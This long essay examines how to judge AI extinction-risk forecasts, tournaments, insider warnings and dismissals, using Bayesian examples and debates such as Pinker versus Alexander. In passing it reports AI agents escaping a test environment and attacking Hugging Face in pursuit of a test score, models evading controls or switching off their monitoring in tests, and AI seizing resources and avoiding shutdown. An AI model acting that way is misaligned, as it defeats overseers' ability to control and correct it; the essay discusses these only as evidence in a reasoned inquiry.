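|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so one can't conclude that the debate made them more worried. Among the concerned, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Three of the six gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics, which was that after the release of GPT-4, governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than these three had expected.

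The concerned group's median estimate, expressed as odds, was 333 times the sceptical group's at the start and about 208 times at the end. The gap narrowed, but the two groups were still far from agreement.

The participants understood each other. When the researchers asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers closely matched the arguments the other side had given. The sceptics thought that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, and that killing every last person is hard. The concerned group thought that survival would require many things to go right, and that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI share human aims. Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, though three people in the concerned group were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and moderators had to step in a few times when exchanges became combative.

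### Why they stayed apart

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament's results, suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

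This fits motivated reasoning, but it also fits other explanations. Someone who honestly believes that AI will be harmless until it suddenly becomes very powerful should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. Someone whose friends are mostly worried will overestimate how worried everyone else is, even without wanting to. And if people look for confirmation when nobody can check their answers, sceptics should do it too, since forecasters are as safe from embarrassment with a low number for 2100 as with a high one.

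Poor incentives can explain why people felt free to keep their forecasts, but not why one side chose 25% and the other 0.1%. Several tournament participants blamed the format instead. One had never seen a comment thread produce the kind of conversation that changes people's minds, and had wanted calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. But the gap remained very large in the adversarial collaboration, which provided calls, moderators and better-prepared opponents, so the format can't have been the main obstacle.

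Differences in world view explain more of what the participants said. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100. But when the researchers asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

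The two groups disagreed much less about the longer term. The researchers asked for the probability that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population through misalignment, or make human life very unhappy. The median answer was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. If the sceptics had mainly wanted to avoid sounding alarmist, 30% would be a strange answer, though it may be less embarrassing to predict a disaster centuries away than one in one's own lifetime.

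Social influence may still have shaped these world views before the project began. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for future events that would change participants' minds about AI risk, and one of the most informative for each group was whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers recognise that this could be normative influence but think informational influence more likely. A study could tell the two apart by asking participants to imagine that their peers had changed their minds but could give no reason. Someone who would follow them in public, but not in an anonymous forecast, would be seeking acceptance.

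The lack of convergence is also less surprising because the researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement, and the sceptics had already kept their views through one tournament. Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects often don't change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, respondents described some change of belief in about 34% of answers, described none in 24% and said it was complicated in 41%.

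World views therefore seem to explain the gap best, and the lack of feedback explains why it lasted. Social motives may have influenced which world view each person found natural, but neither project could test that.

Someone who learned of both projects should not count them as independent results, because all the sceptics in the second had taken part in the first. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander took this view of the superforecasters' low estimates. He had lowered his own estimate the first time they produced such a result, and saw no reason to lower it again each time they repeated it.

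### How the forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, covers 38 of them. Four were about AI performance, three on sets of test questions (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

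| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups had expected slower progress. The experts' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. The results are far from independent, because AI models that suddenly improve at mathematics and reading will do better on all four. Multiplying the ratios between the experts' probabilities and the superforecasters' gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' view of AI if the results were independent. If the correlation were 0.7, the four questions would count as about 1.3 independent ones, and the ratio would fall to roughly 4.

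The experts' lead also disappeared on other subjects. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts expected all technology to advance quickly and happened to be right about AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

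Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, so participants' errors can't have been perfectly correlated. But the institute's later work shows that the median can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes. The AI experts on its panel disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. They also report that the vast majority of forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence.

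So far, the panel has underestimated AI progress on at least one measure. The median expert expected AI's best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, years ahead of the forecast. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

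People who fear AI have sometimes forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their median forecasts for AI research benchmarks in 2025 were mostly accurate. Anyone who dismissed them as alarmists would have ignored a useful source of short-run forecasts.

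Forecasts of rapid AI progress also have a poor record. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021.

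These examples are famous partly because they failed. People who expect rapid progress similarly like to recall experts who were too cautious. Anyone can pick examples that support what they already believe. Forecasting tournaments are a fairer test because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and in recent tournaments forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

### From capabilities to extinction

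The institute found no link in the tournament between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risks. If Daniel learns that the worried forecasters were right about benchmarks, these results don't support concluding that they are right about extinction too. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of extinction. Only 38 questions had resolved, so the institute could have missed a weak link.

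Capability is only one part of the extinction claim, and how much it matters depends on a person's other beliefs. If Daniel rejects the claim only because he doubts that AI will become so capable, becoming certain that it will would raise his credence in the claim from 0.9% to 9%. If he already expects the capability and doubts only that losing control would be fatal, becoming certain of the capability would raise his credence only from 0.8% to 0.9%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, so faster progress alone would not bring their credence in extinction close to 20%.

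Skill at short-run forecasting may not carry over to questions about the distant future. Most research on forecasting covers events up to two years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study of some political questions in which experts' 25-year forecasts still beat simple extrapolation, though they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts. Nobody has a track record on 75-year forecasts, or on events that have never happened.

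Evidence about control would be more useful than another benchmark. One of the best questions the sceptics and the concerned found was whether, by 2030, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and the lack of one would reassure the concerned. The researchers calculated that the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

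## Judging a single person's warning or dismissal

People are more likely to hear about AI risk from one person than from expert surveys or forecasting tournaments, which few people read. That person might be a researcher who resigns and goes on television, or a famous professor who calls the whole idea preposterous. Ruth may trust the researcher and Daniel the professor, and each may suspect that the other's source wants attention or money.

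People who warn about AI risk or dismiss it offer arguments and testimony, usually mixed together. "AI agents have already broken out of a test environment, so more capable ones could too" is an argument. Listeners can examine the reasons for themselves, so the speaker's motives hardly matter. Someone who says "I have worked on these systems for years and I'm frightened" is giving testimony, which means asking listeners to believe something because the speaker believes it or has seen it. The speaker's motives then matter a great deal.

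### Motives don't refute arguments

Someone who rejects a claim because of how people came to believe it commits the genetic fallacy. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur, called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that people fear mainly because of films and other science fiction. He may be right about why people fear it, but the risk could still be real, since submarines and moon landings also appeared in fiction first. Mounk mentioned a theory that such fiction adds to the danger, because AI systems learn from text that includes stories about machines taking over.

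In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a common version of this mistake. His imaginary Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis answered that you have to show that a man is wrong before you explain why he made the error. If he claims to have a large bank balance, you check the sums first, and it only makes sense to ask about wishful thinking if they are wrong.

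A commenter on the political writer Hanania's website wrote, without doing the sums, that people who obsess over AI extinction are clearly seeking status by showing off how clever they are. One could say the same of people who scoff at the risk, so the remark fails the sign-flip test.

In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Singal objects to what he calls the weirdo argument. Many people who worry about AI belong to the effective altruism movement or the overlapping rationalist community that Yudkowsky founded, where unconventional ways of living are common, and critics use this as a shortcut to dismiss what they say. His example is the computer scientist Cal Newport, who wrote in the New York Times that some AI leaders' apocalyptic talk doesn't mean they have seen evidence others haven't, because rationalists always talk about AI like that. Singal discloses that he gives money to effective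 altruist causes and knows some people in these communities.

Newport's point is better than Singal allows. If some people would sound the alarm whatever their laboratories found, their alarm is poor evidence of what the laboratories found. That is a fair reason to give their testimony less weight, though it doesn't weaken their arguments. Singal's complaint does apply when Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls these companies' employees "far too weird" to act reasonably. Singal also notices that Newport compared the rationalists unfavourably with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang has more reason than almost anyone to call for calm, so his testimony also deserves less weight.

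People also dismiss warnings because earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong. Doyle mentions Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Failures like his are a reason to put less trust in people who confidently predict catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about any particular danger, a point made even in Palladium's essay on failed apocalypses. We could also only ever see predictions of human extinction fail, since nobody would survive to record a correct one.

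### What "trust me" is worth

A warning should change a listener's mind more if the speaker would have been unlikely to give it if there were no danger. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1:9) that the AI system a company is testing could escape its control, a claim that an insider could know something about.

First she hears a warning from a campaigner who would give one with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 1.125:9 and her credence rises from 10% to about 11%.

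Suppose Ruth hears the warning from an engineer at the company instead. The engineer would lose her job for speaking, so she would give the warning with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 6, the odds become 6:9, and Ruth's credence rises to 40%. The engineer is much less likely than the campaigner to warn of a real danger, but her warning is stronger evidence because she so rarely gives a false one.

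The campaigner's silence would be more informative than his alarm. He has a 10% chance of staying silent if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, so if he said nothing, Ruth's credence in the danger should fall from 10% to about 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to dismissals. If a company spokesman would call the system safe with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.8 if it weren't, his saying so should lower Ruth's credence only to 9%. A safety researcher who has built her career on the danger has more to lose by saying it is small. If she would say so with probability 0.3 when the system is safe and 0.05 when it isn't, her reassurance should lower Ruth's credence to just under 2%.

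Making a large sacrifice shows that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. An engineer might be willing to give up everything she owns to warn the public as soon as she believed the system was dangerous. If the probability that she would come to believe this is 0.30 when it is true and 0.25 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Ruth's credence should rise to about 12%, however much the engineer sacrificed.

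Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real person, but even rough guesses show which facts matter and why an insider's testimony is weaker evidence about extinction than about the system she works on. An engineer can observe a model evading its controls but not what a much more capable one will do in 2045.

### The employees who didn't resign

Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 people, each of whom has a 0.1% chance of publicly resigning over safety this year, whether or not AI is dangerous. On average, five will resign, and the chance that nobody does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. A news story about one such resignation is therefore almost no evidence of danger, because there would almost certainly have been one anyway.

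It would be different if the chance depended on the facts and Ruth had picked the person in advance. Suppose a real danger would triple each employee's chance of resigning to 0.3%, and that Ruth has a cousin at one of the companies. If her cousin resigns, the likelihood ratio is 3 and Ruth's credence should go from 10% to 25%. If she reads about a stranger because he resigned, she needs to know how many people resigned altogether. She should expect about 15 resignations if the danger is real and five if it isn't. For *k* independent resignations, the likelihood ratio is approximately 3ᵏ × e⁻¹⁰:

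| Public resignations | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 23% |

On these assumptions, five dramatic resignations would be strong evidence that there is no danger, because a real danger would have led to more. Actual resignations are less informative, because colleagues talk to each other and leave together, contracts keep some of them quiet, and most employees may be unable to recognise the danger.

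Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* names only five people: Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023; Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024; and William Saunders, Steve Adler and Mrinank Sharma. Sharma said in February 2026 that the world was in peril and that he would study poetry. Doyle adds Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who said in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

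Anyone who counts these cases has to read what each person said. *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* is Shapira's interview with Alex Turner, who gave that estimate but resigned over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Leike complained about his company's priorities, which is also different from warning of extinction. Nobody has counted the people who left silently because they thought the safety work was pointless.

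### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing the methods behind today's AI before they began to warn about it in 2023. Hinton resigned from Google to speak more freely. According to Doyle, he later put the chance of extinction from AI within thirty years at roughly 10 to 20%.

He probably gave up little by resigning, since he was 75 and already famous. He risked more by saying that his life's work might be a disaster. It would have been easier to protect his reputation by saying that the technology was safe in good hands. He did gain a much larger audience, though he hardly needed one to secure his standing among scientists.

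Hinton also gave a reason that people can assess without trusting him. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly by copying the numbers that store what they have learned, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, with words. This supports the claim that AI could come to know far more than any person, but not the claim that people will be unable to control it.

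Bengio kept his university post and moved much of his research to AI safety. He has since led an international scientific report on the subject and founded a non-profit laboratory, so his warning has brought him influence as well as criticism. By his own account, he had known the arguments for years without taking them to heart, and had thought human-level AI was at least decades away. He also came to think that, like other researchers, he had wanted to feel good about his work, and that this had made it hard to accept that it might be dangerous.

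Bengio's account is useful because it describes motivated reasoning from the inside and doesn't flatter him. But people who have changed their minds tend to explain the old belief by bias and the new one by evidence. A former believer in AI doom could likewise say that he had believed in it because fear made him feel important. Bengio's account is evidence about his own case, and it can't establish that other researchers who dismiss the danger do so for the same reason.

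The two men's changes of mind are also weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, because the men had worked together for years, changed their minds within months of each other and were reacting to the same chatbots.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic. Prospect, a British magazine, quotes him as saying that the companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He therefore made three claims: the companies are racing, their employees are afraid, and that fear is justified.

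Coxon was well placed to see whether the first two claims were true. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, supports both, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build AI that improves itself and that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear the result. Coxon knows roughly as much about the third claim as his colleagues do, and none of them has seen a superintelligent system.

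Coxon gave up his salary, and NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before his equity had vested. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an attack on the AI safety movement, emphasizes how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. A short stay would mean he had less time to see what the company was doing.

Coxon gained national television interviews and enormous publicity, but his sincerity should be judged by what he could expect when he posted his thread. Noahpinion notes that earlier researchers had made similar moves and statements with far less effect, and can't say why this one spread so far. Perhaps people were already frightened by the attack on Hugging Face or by the news that AI had solved a famous mathematical problem. Coxon could have hoped for fame but had little reason to count on it. The size of his audience is evidence of the public's mood in September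 2026, but not evidence that AI will cause extinction.

Evan Hubinger backed Coxon and stayed at Anthropic, so he gave up less by giving his warning. Dario Amodei soon agreed with Coxon too, which suggests that Hubinger was in little danger of losing his job, though he may not have known that when he spoke. As head of alignment science, he also benefits if people think alignment is important. In his favour, he knows more than most people about how AI systems come to act against their makers' intentions, and he called the risk from present models low. Someone who would warn of danger in any circumstances would be less likely to say that.

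Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate, more than 10% within a decade, was "not unreasonable". According to Prospect, the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked how this fitted with his own estimate of 10 to 20% over thirty years. He may have become more worried, thought most of the danger would come early, or been polite about a colleague's guess. Viewers learned that an eminent scientist was worried, but they could not tell which of these explained his answer.

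### LeCun

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had worked closely with both, yet he puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. People with nearly the same credentials disagree by a factor of a thousand or more, so a person's prizes and experience aren't enough to show whether their estimate is right.

Yann LeCun dismissed the danger for years while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which had a great deal to lose from regulation. He later left to start a company that builds a different kind of AI from today's chatbots, so he now has a commercial reason to call chatbots a dead end. But he held both opinions before he had that reason, and changing employers didn't alter them, so money is a poor explanation of his view. However, someone who has said the same thing through every advance since 2014 would probably have said it whether or not the danger was growing, so a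 new dismissal from him should change few minds. The same is true of a new warning from Yudkowsky. Their arguments deserve more attention than the fact that they have repeated them.

### Pinker and Alexander

The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander contains good arguments, fair points about each other's record, and insults. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping to spread, that people fear AI only because they are male, that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles", and that they are paranoid. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), writing that such debates reward clever put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one, in which an opponent began by calling his hair effeminate.

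Pinker denied calling Alexander names and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, starting with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. His distinction is a fair defense of that word, which describes an idea, but it would not excuse a remark about the sex or private lives of the people who hold the idea.

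He first argued that people who predict superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, whereas any real intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He had made a similar case in 2023. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* reproduces his comparison of IQ to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also have better sound systems, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work or show that anyone can build a supervehicle.

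Alexander replied that his case needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at everything, that the same methods will produce further models, and that nobody has given a reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He also cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. He mentioned a spoof paper from 2017 that claimed to prove machines can never be larger than people, since a thing can be long but thin, or tall but light, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

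Alexander has the stronger argument here. Pinker is right that the need for observation and experiment limits what an AI could work out by thought alone, for instance in medicine, but an AI could be very dangerous without being omniscient. This supports the claim about capability, but it doesn't establish that AI would cause extinction, because it leaves open whether people would lose control.

Pinker has argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. A reader of an earlier exchange, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, quotes his phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" and objects that the worried side assumes no such lust. That side's argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so an AI might seize resources just to finish its task. The agents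 that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a test score and did not need a wish to dominate in order to do damage. But they were very far from killing anyone, and the two sides should be arguing about how far this tendency would go in a more capable system.

Each man also attacked the other's record. Alexander recalled that in 2022 and 2023 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome simple failures, such as miscounting trophies on a table, but they soon did. Pinker had already admitted some of this in his letter. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. The admission is to his credit, but it is also a reason to put less weight on his next forecast of what AI can't do.

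In November, Pinker (2026) answered in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by citing *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander had helped to write. *AI 2027* had given 2027 as the single most likely year, and Pinker noted that 2027 was about six weeks away. This is a fair way to test its forecasts of AI progress, but it doesn't yet test its forecast of extinction, because in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI doesn't kill people until mid-2030.

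| Remark | Kind | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker: intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each with limits | Argument | How capable AI can become |
| Alexander: each generation of models has been better than the last | Argument | How capable AI can become |
| Pinker: intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate | Argument | Whether people would lose control |
| Alexander: Pinker underestimated earlier models | Track record | Trust in Pinker's forecasts of AI progress |
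| Pinker: 2027 is six weeks away | Track record | Trust in Alexander's forecasts of AI progress |
| People fear AI because they are male or live oddly (Alexander's account of what Pinker said or spread) | Remark about persons | Nothing about AI |
| Alexander: Pinker's writing has been "dishonorable" | Remark about a person | Nothing about AI |

Alexander admitted that he had proposed the debate to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watch him squirm, not to find the truth. He had given better advice years earlier, which is quoted on a page of quotations titled *Steven Pinker*. He told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect didn't matter, and that they should treat him as a black box that produces ideas and arguments, and evaluate what comes out.

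Alexander and Pinker agree more than their tone suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and wants independent oversight. Robbins (2026) observes in a satire, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. But Alexander puts the probability of extinction between a fifth and a third, and Pinker dismisses such numbers as "moods with decimal points". Pinker is sneering, but he is also reasonably asking how Alexander arrived at his numbers.

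### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics explain the warnings as advertising. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, so customers and investors may want a share of it. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, is sceptical of the industry's account of where its technology is heading. According to the essay's full title, the companies want people to believe AI is this dangerous so that they can fill their pockets.

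Kantrowitz disagrees, writing in Big Technology that the warnings have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. He concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they would be "a massive failure".

His reply is strong for September 2026 and weaker for earlier years. The failure of a campaign doesn't show that there was no campaign. From 2023 to 2025, company leaders could speak of extinction and face little regulation as a result, so they risked little by doing so. They risked more once politicians started to act on the warnings. Executives who kept warning after that gave better evidence that they meant it.

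The Dossier claims that Amodei and Altman want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That could be true of inspections and licences, which cost a small firm proportionally more. According to Noahpinion, Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill that would ban superintelligence and imprison people who work on it for up to twenty years. The claim is hard to believe of that bill, because a company that only wanted protection from competitors should oppose it and support inspections and licences instead. The Dossier also treats it as suspicious that Amodei did not condemn Coxon. If he had, other critics would have called it a cover-up, so his response is no evidence either way.

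The claim that warnings about AI are marketing fits some speakers much better than others. It could apply to a chief executive who is raising money. It fits poorly for Bengio, who worked at a university, or Coxon, who told the public that his employer was gambling with their lives. It also can't explain where the fear came from, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, before OpenAI existed. If fear of AI were good for sales, Huang should be spreading it, since his company sells the chips. A critic could reply that he is reassuring regulators, but then the same commercial motive would explain both warnings and reassurances.

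Kantrowitz adds that speaking out can be good marketing for whistleblowers, who may get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that campaign against AI. He rightly says this doesn't invalidate their warnings, but it does affect how strong their warnings are as evidence. Suppose the prospect of fame raises the engineer's chance of speaking from 0.3 to 0.4 if the danger is real, and from 0.05 to 0.15 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2.7, so her warning raises Ruth's credence from 10% to 23% instead of 40%. People who resign after Coxon know how much attention he received, so their resignations are somewhat weaker evidence than his was. Well-known sceptics also get columns and podcast invitations, so their dismissals need the same correction.

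### Do the warners know?

A warning can be sincere and still come from someone who doesn't know. The article in Prospect criticises journalists for hardly examining where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and for assuming that people who make a technology must understand it best. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that industry insiders are believed too readily whether they promise wonders or disasters, while outside critics are categorised as sceptics.

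The complaint is fair, because extinction would depend on how AI systems behave, how governments and companies respond, how easily a weapon could kill everyone, and whether people could recover from a partial disaster. Someone who trains language models is an expert on the first of these at most. Big Technology calls the percentages guesswork that only seems mathematical. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration doubted the later steps most, where an AI researcher's opinion has no special authority.

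But much of the article is about whether machines could be conscious and the myths the industry has spread about its own genius. An AI system could do great harm without being conscious, and the industry's vanity doesn't reduce the danger. The writer also questions the warners' expertise more closely than that of the critics he quotes. A linguist or a philosopher may know a great deal about language and the power of technology companies, but no more than Coxon about whether people could keep control of a superintelligent system. Pinker's knowledge of the human mind doesn't make him an expert on that question either.

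### Questions to ask

These questions apply equally to a person who warns of extinction and to one who dismisses it:

1. What exactly does the person claim will happen, how likely do they think it is, and by when? "It could kill us all" and "that's science fiction" are both too vague to assess.
2. Which parts can you check without trusting them? Check those first, and ignore the person's motives while you do it.
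3. What have they seen that you haven't? Coxon saw how his colleagues talked, and that supports his claim about their fears better than his claim about the future.
4. How likely would they have been to say the same thing if it were false? Look for occasions when they said something their own side didn't want to hear.
5. What could they expect to lose and gain at the moment they spoke? Leave out rewards that nobody could have foreseen.
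6. How did you come to hear of this person, and how many people in the same position said nothing, or said the opposite?
7. How have their earlier forecasts turned out on the part of the claim that is in dispute? A good record on benchmarks is not a record on control.
8. What would change their mind? If Coxon named a safety test that would reassure him, or Pinker named an AI failure that would alarm him, listeners could watch for the result and rely less on either man's word.

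## Checking one's own belief

Anyone who has put these questions to Coxon or Pinker should also answer them about their own belief, which is harder. The smoke experiment suggested that people may not notice how others affect them, so introspection is unlikely to reveal a social motive. A written record works better, because another person, or the same person a year later, can compare it with what happened.

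1. Write down the claim, the date by which it should have come true, and your credence in it.
2. List the evidence that moved your credence, with the date and size of each change.
3. Name the people whose respect you would lose by raising your credence, and those whose respect you would lose by lowering it.
4. Take the evidence that impressed you most and imagine that it had pointed the other way.
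5. State the opposing case so that the people who hold it would accept it as theirs.
6. Name observations that would raise your credence and observations that would lower it.
7. Commit to a forecast or a bet on something that will be settled within a few years.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Psychologists have tested some of the steps separately, mostly on subjects other than AI.

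### A dated record

Suppose Nadia works for an AI safety group and gives a 40% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. Her record might look like this:

| Date | What moved her | Credence afterwards | Factor by which her odds rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Nothing yet (the week she joined) | 5% | |
| June 2024 | Reports of AI models evading their controls in tests | 9.5% | 2 |
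| November 2024 | Finding out that all her colleagues were above 30% | 25% | 3.2 |
| March 2026 | Tests she ran herself, in which a model switched off its monitoring | 40% | 2 |

Her odds have risen from 1:19 to 2:3, a factor of 12.7. The test results account for a factor of 4 and her colleagues for the remaining factor of 3.2. Without the record, she would probably say that the tests had convinced her, though they account for only about half of the change in her log odds.

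The dates matter because people who have changed their minds tend to remember their old opinion as closer to the new one than it was. If Nadia reconstructed the table from memory today, she might put her starting credence at 15%, which would make everything that has happened since look less important.

She can also ask how surprising her rise from 5% to 40% is. If her 5% was honest and she has updated correctly since, the chance in 2023 that she would ever reach 40% was at most 5/40, or one in eight. If that chance had been higher, her expected future credence would have been above 5%, and she should have raised her estimate at once. Honest people sometimes make such a climb, so this is only a reason to go back over the entries. The check is much weaker for a sceptic. Someone who has fallen from 20% to 1% has gone from 80% to 99% confidence that AI will not cause extinction, and the chance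 of that could have been as high as 80/99, or 81%.

### Whose respect is at stake

Grace thinks social pressure biases public conversation about danger towards nonchalance, and that each person should try to adjust for this. For Daniel, whose colleagues laugh at the subject, that would mean giving alarming evidence somewhat more weight than feels natural. The same adjustment could make Nadia's errors worse, because the people around her may reward alarm. The direction of the adjustment therefore depends on what each person's circle rewards.

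It also matters who sees the record. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability, in which people expect to have to justify their judgements. Accountability often failed to improve them. People who knew what their audience thought tended to shift towards its view, and people who had already committed themselves mostly looked for better defences. Accountability encouraged self-critical thinking mainly when people learned of it before forming an opinion. It also helped if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, kept its own views to itself, and cared more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about any particular answer.

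Nadia's director is therefore a poor choice of reader, and so is a journalist who has called AI doom nonsense. A statistician who has never told her what he thinks about AI would be better. He can probably help her more with the next safety report than with the last one, since she has already made up her mind about that one. Before opening the next report, she could promise to explain to him how she weighed it.

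### Imagining the opposite result

The fourth step has the best-known experimental support. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) showed studies of whether the death penalty deters murder to people with firm opinions on it. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Considering the opposite result reduced bias more. Another experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave the same result. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced bias.

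Telling people to be fair probably achieves little because most think they already are. Considering the opposite gives them something specific to do. Nadia can imagine that the model in her March tests had not interfered with its monitoring. She might then have objected that the tests were too easy, or that the model had recognised them as tests. If either objection is sound, it may also apply to her actual result. Daniel can do the same with a safety test that went well. The purpose is to find faults they would have looked for if they had disliked the result. They don't have to reach the same conclusion about the real and imagined results, since people can have honest reasons to check a surprising result more carefully.

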